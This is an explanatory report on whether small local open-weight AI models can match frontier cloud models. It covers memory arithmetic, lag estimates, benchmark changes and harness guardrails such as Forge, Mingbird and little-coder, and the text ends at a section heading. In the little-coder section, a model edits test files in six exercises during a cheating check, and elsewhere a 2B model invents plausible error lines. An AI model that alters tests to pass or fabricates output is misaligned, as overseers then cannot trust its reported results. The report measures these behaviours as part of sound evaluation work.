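# Can small local AI models match frontier cloud models with better harnesses and tools?

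## What are local models, frontier models and harnesses?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. It then computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows*, a set of teaching notes from the University of New Mexico, explains that each parameter begins as a random number and that training adjusts it billions of times by comparing the model's predictions with real text. People measure a model's size by its number of parameters, in billions (B) or trillions (T).

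Frontier models are the strongest models available at a given date. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually keep their models' parameters private and sell access through a cloud service. Open-weight models have published parameters, so anyone may download and run them, but many are far too large for a home machine. In this report, a local model is an open-weight model with roughly 1 to 35 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer or a single workstation graphics card. Researchers have no agreed cut-off for small models, and those Quanta Magazine describes have up to around 10 billion parameters.

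In August 2026, Qwen (2026), the model team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published a model with 2.4 trillion parameters and, two days later, one with 27 billion, about one ninetieth of the size. Both are open-weight, but only the smaller one is local. The makers of closed frontier models seldom publish a size. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, put the best models at about a trillion parameters in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. People disagree about how much good software around a small model can make up for such a difference in size.

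### Why size decides where a model runs

A computer needs a model's parameters in fast memory, because it reads them again for each token it produces. The space they take follows from a short sum:

weight memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

"Weights" is the common name for the stored parameters, and dividing by 8 converts bits to bytes. Makers commonly release models at 16 bits per parameter. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, often 8 or 4. This means rounding the parameters, since a 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, and the rounding causes some loss of quality.

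At 4 bits, a 27B model needs 27 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 billion bytes, or 13.5 GB. A 1.6T model needs 800 GB. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card, has 24 GB, so one card can hold the 27B model, but the 1.6T model would need 34.

Real files are larger than the calculated size because people who quantise models keep the more sensitive parts at higher precision. On the download page *Qwen3.8 27B GGUF*, the version that most users should take is 17.77 GB, against 54.66 GB at 16 bits. A hobbyist's smaller version, *Qwen3.8 27B MagicQuant GGUF*, is 15.7 GB. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 0.25% worse than the 16-bit original's. That loss is small, but an average could hide damage to rarer skills. *DeepSeek V4*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), gives a size of 865 GB for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 1.6T-parameter open-weight model from the Chinese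 company DeepSeek. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, lists a mixture of 4-bit and 8-bit parameters for it, which explains why it exceeds the 800 GB needed at 4 bits throughout.

A dense model uses every parameter to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many interchangeable blocks and uses only a few of them for each token, so its makers give a total parameter count and an active count. The computer needs enough memory to hold all the parameters, but its speed depends mostly on the active count, which determines how much it must read and calculate per token. The table applies the formula to five open-weight models.

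| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weight memory at 4 bits | Data read per token at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 27B | 27B | 13.5 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 3B | 17.5 GB | 1.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284B | 13B | 142 GB | 6.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6T | 49B | 800 GB | 24.5 GB |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2.4T | 95B | 1,200 GB | 47.5 GB |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash reads less data per token than the dense 27B model, but it takes up 142 GB of memory while running, which is too much for a personal computer.

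A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, counting both the input and its own output. The computer stores intermediate results for every token already in the context so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Qwen3.8-27B has a window of 262,144 tokens and 64 layers, or successive stages of computation. According to Qwen's published specification, 16 of those layers each store 2,048 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that is 64 KB per token, so a full window would need about 17 GB on top of the weights. The other 48 layers keep a summary whose size does not grow with the text.

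ApX's *Qwen 3.8 27B*, an online hardware calculator, allows another 2.5 GB for the running software. On a 24 GB card with the 17.77 GB file, that leaves about 3.7 GB, enough for about 57,000 tokens. (ApX counts four times as much memory per token, 256 KB, which would be right if all 64 layers stored results in this way.) So a local model may support a long context window, while its owner's hardware has room for only about a fifth of it.

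### What a harness does

A model by itself only produces text. It cannot open a file, run a program or search the web. The harness is the software around the model that does these things for it. It builds the prompt, offers tools, runs the actions specified in the model's output, trims the history and determines when to stop. Some researchers call it a "scaffold". Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, define an agent as a model coupled with a harness, and ask whether the bottleneck in an agent's performance lies in the model, the harness or the fit between them.

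A tool call is a structured request from the model for the harness to do something, such as run a command, edit a file or search the web. Tool calls drive a simple loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes for the company's coding harness, Codex. Suppose a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.

1. The harness builds a prompt. It joins general instructions, a description of each tool, notes on which folders the model may change, and the user's request.
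2. The model replies, either with a message for the user or with a tool call. Here it asks for a command that prints the README file.
3. The harness executes the tool call on the user's machine, within the permissions that the user has set.
4. The harness appends the tool call and its result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again, which leads back to step 2.
5. The loop stops when the model replies without a tool call, for instance with a message that the diagram is now in place.

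The prompt grows with every pass. Bolin notes that a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, which can exhaust the context window, so Codex replaces the history with a shorter version once it exceeds a set length.

Retrieval means finding text outside the model, such as on the web or in the user's own files, and placing it in the prompt. In this loop, it is one more tool call. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven harnesses and found that none of them looks up code by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. They search for exact words and file names instead. Parametric knowledge, by contrast, consists of facts that a model can state without looking anything up, because its parameters store them.

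The smallest harness that Barbaste and colleagues examined, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code at its core and one tool, a command line. Codex has about 1.1 million lines. Yet mini-SWE-agent's developers report coding scores in the same range as those of far larger systems. The scores come from different models at different dates, so they can't be used to rank the harnesses. They are consistent, though, with what Barbaste and colleagues saw in the code, which is that most of the extra code in larger harnesses is for safety, user interfaces and extensions.

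### The dispute

One side holds that a small model needs only the ability to reason, since tools can supply the rest. In June 2025 Karpathy gave this idea its usual name, the "cognitive core", and defined it as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability" (quoted on the forum page *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*). In the interview with Patel, Karpathy said that most of the internet text in training data is junk, and that large models use most of their parameters to memorise it. He suggested that in 20 years, with cleaner training data and a much better model to learn from, about a billion parameters might be enough for a model that thinks well, recognises what it does not know and looks it up. Also in June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described his ideal as "a very tiny model that has superhuman reasoning capabilities", with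 an enormous context and every imaginable tool. Altman called it "sort of ridiculous" to use models as databases, but said OpenAI was not about to ship such a model, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI's enterprise business surging, says Altman* (2025). The evidence so far gives the idea some support. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke notes that GPT-3, with 175B parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, while a later model 58 times smaller scored about 65%.

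The other side holds that facts have to be stored somewhere, and that a small model has no room for them. Goedecke, who takes both positions seriously, describes the parameters as a compressed copy of the training text, so a model with more parameters can keep more of it. Search can fetch a missing fact, but only if the model detects the gap, searches for the right thing and interprets the result correctly. Reasoning itself may also depend on stored knowledge. People learn a technique from concrete examples before they can generalise it, and Goedecke suspects that a model stripped of the examples might lose the technique as well. Goedecke also cites Anthropic research that found more abstract concepts in larger models. A question about dogs activated "animal" and "pet" in a large model, but only "dog" in a small one. If good reasoning needs such concepts and they need many parameters, no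 harness can add them to a small model. Karpathy partly agrees, and wants the core to keep a basic curriculum of knowledge, because a model that looks everything up cannot think in its head. The two sides still disagree about how large that curriculum has to be.

### What the tests ask, and what closing the gap means

Most of the evidence comes from a few kinds of test. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real problem report from an open-source software project and runs the project's own tests on the changed code. Terminal-Bench sets tasks in a computer's command line, such as building a program or repairing a configuration, and checks the state of the machine afterwards. SimpleQA and similar tests ask short factual questions with a single correct answer, usually with search switched off. A score on either of the coding tests depends on both the model and the harness, whereas SimpleQA without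 search measures almost nothing but parametric knowledge.

People may mean different things when they say that small models are closing the gap. The most demanding meaning is that a local model scores as well as the best frontier model publicly available on the same date. Frontier models keep improving, so a local model can get better every month and still be no closer by this standard.

Others mean a shorter lag, the time a local model takes to reach a score that a frontier model once had. Qwen's own comparisons for its 27B model are of this type, because they use Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that already had a successor. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the local model scored 73.0 and Opus 4.6 scored 78.2. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified, the local model scored 61.7 and Opus 4.6 scored 53.4. These two scores are not strictly comparable, because Qwen corrected faulty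 tasks before running its own model but took the Opus score from Anthropic's published figure. Even a lead on comparable scores would only have shown that a local model had caught up with an older frontier model. Patel's case for small models has the same limit. Patel rates gpt-oss-20b, a 20B open-weight model from OpenAI, far above the original GPT-4, a 2023 model that Patel says has more than a trillion parameters.

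A third group means that local models are good enough for most tasks, without comparing them to frontier models. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that an 8B model is "actually pretty good" for a lot of tasks. This is plausible for tasks that can only be done so well. If an email summary is already correct and clear, a stronger model can't improve it much. Goedecke is more doubtful, because people's demands rise with what the best models can do. A model as strong as GPT-3.5 on a phone once sounded transformative, but by 2025 small models had passed that level and, in Goedecke's view, most were still toys.

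The meaning of "match" matters a good deal when judging a harness. Suppose a new harness adds ten points to both a local model's score and a frontier model's. The gap between them stays the same, but the local model is now closer to the frontier model's score under the old harness, and someone whose work needed those ten points can now do it on a laptop.

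## How far behind are models that fit on a personal computer?

On general tests, the best local models reach a given score roughly six months to a year after a frontier model first did. Even a short lag can leave a large gap in scores, and at any given time these models score well below the best frontier models.

### The lag on a gaming card

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, first worked out the largest model that fits on Nvidia's best gaming card of the day. It counted 0.54 bytes per parameter, which is typical at 4 bits, and set aside about 7 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for the running software. The limit comes to about 28B parameters on the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40B on its 32 GB successor, the RTX 5090. Epoch then plotted the scores of the best open-weight models below the limit against release date and fitted a straight line to them. It did the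 same for frontier models, and the lag is the average distance between the two lines.

| Measure | What it consists of | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder relative of the MMLU exam | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combined score from many tests | 6.3 months |
| LM Arena | People's votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

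The three shorter lags partly measure the same thing, because the Artificial Analysis index of the time included GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The longest lag comes from LM Arena, the only measure without fixed questions. That fits Epoch's warning that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks and may lag somewhat further in real use. But small models were gaining 125 rating points a year on LM Arena, against 80 for frontier models, so that lag was shrinking.

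Two of Epoch's assumptions probably make the lag look a little short. Epoch sized the models at 4 bits but took their scores from other people's tests, which probably ran on servers at higher precision. Epoch also allowed little memory for context. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, could average 20,000 tokens of output by 2025. At that length the context takes about 16 GB, which leaves room for only about 25B parameters on an RTX 5090. Newer designs need less memory for context. Qwen3.8-27B stores 64 KB per token, so 20,000 tokens take 1.3 GB.

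Epoch's data end in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, provides a rough newer estimate. Qwen 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, scores 144.9. Epoch AI lists it as the hosted version of a model with 35B total and 3B active parameters. OpenAI's o3, released ten months earlier, scores 147.3, which suggests a lag of roughly ten months. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score among models released that February, 156.6, about 12 points above Qwen 3.5 Flash. The lag estimate is imprecise because it relies on one small model, whose score has an uncertainty range of 141 to 151, but ten months is within the earlier range of 6 to 12 months.

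Points on this index have no meaning by themselves. According to Epoch AI, when the index launched, a five-point difference corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete. If that relationship still holds, 12 points would be about a fivefold difference in task length.

### Larger open-weight models are closer

Many reports that open-weight models are catching up concern models too large to fit on any personal computer. According to Epoch, the most capable open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier since January 2026 by 8 points on Epoch's index and by four months on average. Qwen 3.5 Flash trails by more on both measures.

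In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), machine learning researcher and author Sebastian Raschka measures the lag in days. He takes an open-weight model's score and looks back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model had matched it. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an item response theory estimate. Item response theory, a method from exam design, estimates ability from the difficulty of the questions a candidate gets right, so it can compare models that took different tests.

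On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the model didn't change. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Ergo has 1.1T total parameters, 55B of them active, so its weights take 550 GB at 4 bits, the memory of 23 RTX 4090 cards.

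Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, found that the time large open-weight models need to match closed ones has been halving. They split the history of language models into eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measured how long an open-weight model took to match the closed model that began the era. It took 8.5 months for the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1, and between 4.8 and 6 months for the agent models that began in late 2025, depending on which closed model counts as the first. Their comparison gives no evidence of the same speedup for local models.

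### Why a short lag can leave a large gap

The gap in scores between local and frontier models is whatever the frontier has gained during the lag. If local models are always six months behind and the frontier gains one point a month, the gap is 6 points. If the frontier speeds up to two points a month, the gap grows to 12, although the lag is still six months and the local models are now improving twice as fast as before.

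In Epoch's table, local models improved between January and August 2025 but fell further behind frontier models. In January, the best frontier score on the Artificial Analysis index was 52, for o1, and the best local score was 41, for a 32B model from DeepSeek. By August, GPT-5 had 69 and the best local model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had 53, so the gap had grown from 11 points to 16. The lag in time had also grown. A frontier model had first passed 41 about four months before the DeepSeek model's release, and had first passed 53 six months before the Qwen model's.

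### The Densing Law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, put a number on how quickly small models improve. Several of them work at Tsinghua University in Beijing or at ModelBest, a company that makes small models, so they have some interest in the result. They define a model's capability density as a ratio:

density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameters are the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same test score. To estimate this number, the researchers fit a curve relating size to score across reference models of several sizes, then find the size at which the curve reaches the model's score. Density is this number divided by the model's actual parameter count, so a 3B model that scores as well as a 6B reference model has a density of 2. On widely used tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding,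 the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months.

About 3.4 such doublings happen in a year, which cuts the parameters needed for a given score by a factor of about 11. A score that takes 300B parameters today would take about 28B a year from now, and a model of that size fits on a gaming card.

Epoch's figures show what drives this, because they include several models of about the same size. Qwen2.5-32B, released in September 2024, scored 26 on the 2025 version of the Artificial Analysis index. DeepSeek then trained a Qwen model of that size on worked solutions from its own, far larger R1, a method known as distillation. The resulting model, released in January 2025, scored 41. Qwen's QwQ-32B followed in March and scored 48. Qwen had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.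 In July, EXAONE 4.0 32B, from the Korean company LG, scored 51. Scores at this size had nearly doubled in ten months with no more parameters. Karpathy argues that cleaner training text helps too.

Some of that gain comes from extra computation per task, which a parameter count doesn't measure, because reasoning models write far more text per answer. Qwen3.8-27B scores 10 on the current Artificial Analysis index with reasoning switched off and 20 at its highest reasoning setting, where it writes more than three times as much.

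The Densing Law describes how fast the number of parameters needed for a given score falls. It gives no reason to expect the gap to close, because frontier companies can use the same data, distillation and reinforcement learning on models with many more parameters. It also doesn't predict the lag very well. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 has 1.8T parameters, about 67 times as many as Google's Gemma 2 27B. The law therefore predicts a lag of about six doublings, or 21 months, but Gemma 2 passed the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on LM Arena after 12 months. The lag may have been shorter because GPT-4 used its parameters less efficiently than the best small models did, or because voters liked Gemma's style. The tests behind the law reward reasoning as well as knowledge, so the same rate may not hold for rare facts.

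### The strongest local models of 2026

The best local models improved quickly during 2026. In April, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, scored Qwen3.5-27B at 42 and Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39, according to HyperAI Super Neural's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence*. Qwen's score matched GPT-5's at medium reasoning, eight months after OpenAI released that model.

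In August, Qwen3.8-27B scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that this was one point below the 753B-parameter GLM-5.2 and a 1.7T-parameter version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and called Qwen3.8-27B "a truly astonishing model". It also matched GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI cloud model of unknown size.

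The large models in that comparison are open-weight models, which scored below the frontier. On 1 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 and its predecessor Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 62. Qwen3.8-27B was therefore about 10 points behind the frontier when it came out and 14 points behind two weeks later.

On 4 December, Alibaba released Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local deployment. By then Artificial Analysis had replaced its index with a harder version, on which the new model scored 25 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026) reports that no other model with fewer than 150B total parameters scores as high. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored higher than Ling-3.2-air, which has 124B parameters,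 and three points lower than OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. Alibaba reports that it beat Qwen3.8-27B on 10 of 12 tests.

The model's download has about 57B parameters, more than the 35B in its name, according to TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, a software directory's summary of Alibaba's model card. About 20B of the extra parameters are n-gram embeddings, a table in which the model looks up stored numbers for short sequences of tokens. At 4 bits each, 35B parameters take 17.5 GB, close to the 18 GB in 智东西's headline, while 57B take 28.5 GB. The table could be kept in ordinary memory, since the model needs only a few entries per token, but the 35B figure still leaves out this stored information.

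The frontier score on the same index is 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The best local model is 40 points behind, and most are much further back. The median for open-weight models with 4B to 40B parameters is 11. Artificial Analysis reports 14 for the 36B K2 Horizon and 6 for Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Claims that small models have nearly caught up are usually based on one or two models.

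### Do the scores flatter small models?

The gap between Qwen3.8-27B and the best frontier model grew from 14 points in early September to 45 in December. Most of the increase came from the new test. Frontier models had improved slightly, while the local model hadn't changed.

Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of its index on 27 October, the first version in which most of the index (60%) comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers. This matters because a company can train a model on tasks that closely imitate a public benchmark, which raises the model's score more than its general ability. Cloutier and colleagues say that model makers can do this easily. On their own set of tests, Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5, but they prefer Fable for daily work.

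Open-weight models in general fell further behind after the change. The best of them went from 3 points behind the leader to 12, or to 26 counting only models whose weights were already public. The gap may have grown because some companies had tuned their models to the public tests, but harder questions would also spread the scores out. The results for Qwen's 27B model show how uneven the gap is. The right-hand column gives the best score of any model when Artificial Analysis launched the new index.

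| Test | What it asks for | Qwen3.8-27B | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA | Automating office software | 48.2% | 78% |
| GDP.pdf | Reasoning about professional documents | 16.4% | 33% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Code changes that a maintainer would accept | 14.9% | 46% |
| HLE-Diamond | Expert knowledge and reasoning questions | 15.3% | 68% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks | 5.6% | 67% |
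| CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics | 4.0% | 72% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research in a terminal | 0.5% | 63% |

Terminal-Bench is the most striking case. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.8% on version 2.1 when Artificial Analysis ran it, higher than the 73.0% Qwen reported. But on version 4.0 the same model scored 5.6%, while Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%.

Tuning can't be the whole explanation, though. Qwen3.8-27B also fell from 34.2% to 14.9% between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, which is private, so harder tasks are the more likely cause of that drop. The new index also widens the gap between the lowest and highest reasoning settings of the same closed model, from 20 points to 29 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 10 to 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol. If the new scale stretches differences by a factor of 1.5 to 2, that accounts for part of the fourfold increase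 in the open-weight gap. The rest could come from tuning or from a real weakness on long, difficult tasks, and the index scores aren't enough to separate the two.

Defenders of small models reply that most people's work is nothing like research physics. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared models on 25 tasks from his own queue, such as researching start-ups, summarising articles and transcribing podcasts. Another model graded the answers out of 9 without knowing which model had written them. Qwen3.8-27B and the cloud model DeepSeek-V4-Flash both averaged 8.0, and the older Qwen3.6-35B-A3B averaged 7.9. Regrading identical answers moved the scores by 0.16 on average, so the three are tied. The local models used more tokens and took longer. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 369 tokens and 7.2 seconds per task, against 159 tokens and 1.1 seconds for the cloud model.

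One person ran this small test, and its cloud model was not a frontier model. Every score was so close to 9 that a better model could have gained at most about one point. For someone with that workload, a 40-point gap on the index makes little practical difference.

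## What does a harness do for a small model, step by step?

A small model often fails at a multi-step task before the task becomes hard. It writes a tool call in the wrong format, repeats a command that has just failed, or stops without writing a file. A program can catch many of these failures by checking the form of a reply or the contents of a folder. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) groups the remedies by what the designer changes: the text in the context, the tools, or the loop.

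To see where failures occur, suppose a 9B model has to finish a program that scores a game of bowling. The program's folder, which sits inside one called "My Projects", contains written instructions, tests, and a half-finished bowling.py that scores spares correctly but not strikes. A plain harness runs the loop that Bolin described, and a guarded harness adds checks to that loop.

### Tool calls in the wrong format

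The model first asks for the instructions file, but it puts the request in a code block. The plain harness finds no valid tool call in the reply, so it ends the run after one turn, leaving bowling.py unchanged.

Forge, an open-source set of guardrails for local models by Antoine Zambelli of Texas Instruments, handles tool calls in stages. According to the project's README, *forge*, it first checks that each call names a real tool and has the right structure. If the model put the call in a code block or in markup specific to its model family, Forge converts it to the standard form. If the call is still invalid, Forge sends the model a correction and lets it try again, up to three times. Forge also adds a tool that the model must call to send an ordinary message, so any reply without a tool call is a mistake.

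Small error rates matter because a task takes many calls. A model that gets 95% of its steps right completes only 77% of five-step tasks (Zambelli, 2026, *Forge*). By the same calculation, it completes 36% of 20-step tasks. With Forge, an 8B model went from single digits to 84% on the project's 26 test workflows. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic cloud model, went from 85% to 98% on the same workflows with an earlier release. The gap shrank from more than 75 points to about 14. Zambelli wrote both the guardrails and the workflows, so the workflows may suit the guardrails. Scores also depend on the program that serves the model. Identical parameters scored 0% on one such program and 78% on another.

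Constrained decoding prevents format errors instead of repairing them. Before the model picks each token, the software rules out every token that would break the required format. The model can then only write a correctly formatted tool call, though the call may still name the wrong file. Strict formats can also make a model's answers worse.

Neither method helps much if the model doesn't try to call a tool. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) describes a cybersecurity model of about 1B parameters with this problem. Where a tool call should have begun, the model gave the opening token a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, while a 600M model from the same series ranked that token first. A harness had no malformed call to repair, and the researchers fixed the problem by changing the model.

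### Repeating a failed command

Next, the model tries to list the folder. The path contains a space and the command lacks quotation marks, so it fails with an error about too many arguments. The model sends the same command again. A plain harness adds each failed call and its error message to the prompt and continues.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that this record of the failure made every small model tested more likely to write the failed call again. The record contains the exact text of the call, which affected the models more than the error message did. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying from a clean context was the worst method, because it restored the prompt that had produced the mistake. A harness would probably work better if it kept a note of the failure without the text of the call.

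Another remedy is to count failures and repeated calls. Wang and Huang (2026) built *Mingbird*, a harness for 1B to 9B models on Windows. After three failures in a row, it suggests a different strategy. After five calls in a row to one tool, it reminds the model to change course. After eight, if four have the same signature (the tool's name and its arguments in a standard form), it disables the tool for the rest of the task.

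A second study, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026), recorded the bowling example's mistake in a real run. A 0.75B model working in pi, a minimal harness with four tools, tried to list a folder whose path contained a space. It sent 274 listing commands, 273 of them identical. Each failure added 113 tokens to the prompt, until the prompt reached 32,767 tokens and the run stopped. In the Mingbird harness, the same model scored 0.786 out of 1 on the same task. Mingbird disabled the repeated call and, after ten more attempts, cut the context from 7,033 tokens to 2,237. The model then wrote the file.

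Reminders alone can stop a loop. *RADAgent* (2026), an agent that runs genetics software with open-weight models, sent 14 reminders and stopped the loop 12 times. But a rule that looks for identical calls misses a model that alternates between two calls. In one Mingbird run, a 4B model kept loading the same two instruction files in turn until it reached the step limit. The harness sent the maximum of three reminders, but the block never took effect, and the run scored zero on a task that two older versions of the harness had completed.

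### A full context window

Repeated errors, tool descriptions, file contents and test logs all take up space in the context window. Both Mingbird and the coding harness little-coder ran with a window of 32,768 tokens in their tests.

A harness can help a small model by putting less in its prompt at the start. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, the developer itayinbarr describes how little-coder replaces a long manual with skill cards of 80 to 150 tokens, each covering one tool. Each turn, the harness picks cards based on what the model seems about to do, what it did recently and what it just got wrong. It also adds short notes on algorithms when words in the request match them. Together, the cards and notes use at most about 500 tokens per turn. In the bowling exercise, the card on editing files would appear when the model was about to edit one. Short prompts also save time. With descriptions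 of 256 tools in the prompt, a 2B model on Wang and Huang's test machine spent 33.6 seconds reading before each turn.

When the context still fills up, the harness can shorten the history, as Codex does. Many tasks never fill the context. *RADAgent* trimmed its context 24 times in 267 transcripts, and 22 of those cases came from one step of its pipeline, where the input reached 115,495 tokens.

Shortening a command's output can remove text the model needs. For small models, Mingbird keeps only the last 2,500 characters and adds a message advising the model to save the full output to a file and read that. Wang and Huang tested this with a log whose three error lines were about 4,600 characters from the end. A 2B model scored 1.00 without trimming but 0.35 with it, because it ignored the advice and made up three plausible error lines. In a similar test the model did save the output to a file,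 and trimming didn't hurt its score. Wang and Huang concluded that the harness should save long output to a file itself.

### Endless reasoning and overwritten code

With the instructions in its context, the model starts reasoning about strikes, and several thousand tokens later it is still working out how to score the last frame. The plain harness lets it continue, but little-coder stops the model after 2,048 tokens of reasoning, puts the unfinished reasoning back into the prompt and repeats the request with reasoning switched off, so the model has to start on the code. In itayinbarr's tests this happened 0.90 times per exercise on average. The right limit is uncertain, as itayinbarr tested only one. Reasoning doubled Qwen3.8-27B's score on the Artificial Analysis index, so a low limit might prevent some correct answers.

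The model then rewrites bowling.py from scratch. The new version scores strikes but has lost the working code for spares. little-coder's write tool rejects the name of an existing file and returns an error that directs the model to the edit tool, which changes only part of a file. The model tried to rewrite an existing file in about 57% of exercises. Some of those attempts would have been harmless, such as when the file held only an empty function. Mingbird allows overwriting but keeps a backup of the old version.

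### Stopping with nothing finished

Finally, the model reports that the scorer is finished. It has not run the tests, and the score is still wrong when a player rolls a strike in the last frame. The plain harness accepts the report and ends the run. A guarded harness runs the tests first, and when one fails, it adds the failing test to the prompt and continues the run.

Mingbird's version of this has six checks, including whether the model has done any work, whether the task's tests pass, whether the files mentioned in its summary exist, and whether it has completed its plan. When the harness blocks the model from stopping, it also gives the model the next action to take. In Wang and Huang's first study, the harness did this at least once in 40 of 72 runs, and 20 of those 40 runs went on to produce every required file.

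Making the same request in writing did not have this effect. Wang and Huang added an instruction to re-read the task and verify every file to the task text for four harnesses. Mingbird's lead over the other three did not change detectably.

These checks don't supply knowledge the model lacks. According to *It's Not the Size* (2026), which tested models of 2B to 3B parameters, a harness can fix timeouts, broken rules and abandoned formats, but not invented facts. Two of the model families in the study, Gemma and Qwen, completed fewer tasks with a minimal harness than with none, possibly because the extra markup made the prompts harder to follow.

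### little-coder on 225 exercises

itayinbarr tested whether these remedies add up by running one model in two harnesses. The model was Qwen3.5-9B at 4 bits, a 6.6 GB file that ran on a laptop. The test was Aider Polyglot, 225 programming exercises in six languages, each with its own tests. The model gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the failing test output before the second. One harness was little-coder. The other was Aider, an established coding tool, with its context window raised to match little-coder's.

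Under Aider the model solved 43 exercises, or 19.11%. Under little-coder it solved 45.56% on average over two full runs. One of those runs, in which the model solved 101 exercises, compares with Aider as follows:

| | Solved under Aider | Failed under Aider |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved under little-coder** | 32 | 69 |
| **Failed under little-coder** | 11 | 113 |

Some of this is chance. The two little-coder runs disagreed on 47 exercises, about a fifth of the total. Their scores differed by only three exercises, so those 47 must have split 25 to 22. A split of 69 to 11 is far more lopsided. itayinbarr also checked for cheating. The model edited a test file in six exercises and passed two of them, and the edits in those two were harmless.

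The experiment can't show which remedy raised the score, because itayinbarr ran no ablations, tests that switch off one component and leave the rest unchanged. The figures for refused rewrites (57%) and reasoning limits (0.90) show only that those checks were active. The model solved about 18% of its successful exercises on the second attempt, without which the score would have been 37.6%. Aider allows a second attempt too, so retries don't explain the difference between the harnesses.

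A more basic difference between the harnesses might explain little-coder's advantage. In this test, Aider made one model call per attempt, and the model wrote out whole files. little-coder let the model search folders, read files and act for up to 20 turns. Perhaps many small models would gain from 20 turns even without the protections, so a fairer test of the protections would compare little-coder with another harness that allows multiple turns. The extra turns also took time. little-coder averaged 492 seconds per failed exercise, against Aider's 224, but it still solved more exercises per hour, 4.7 against 2.75.

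itayinbarr also points out that little-coder with a 9B model beat several much larger models on Aider's public leaderboard, among them OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview and its 120B open-weight model. Those models ran in Aider, so the comparison changes the model and the harness at once. It shows that a good harness can make up for a lot of size when the larger model has a worse one. It doesn't show how the larger models would score in little-coder, and the post has no such runs. Better software had limits even for the 9B model. The gain over Aider was 35.3 points in Python but only 13.3 in Rust, and some exercises, including a zebra logic puzzle, defeated the model in both harnesses in most languages.

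### Mingbird at four model sizes

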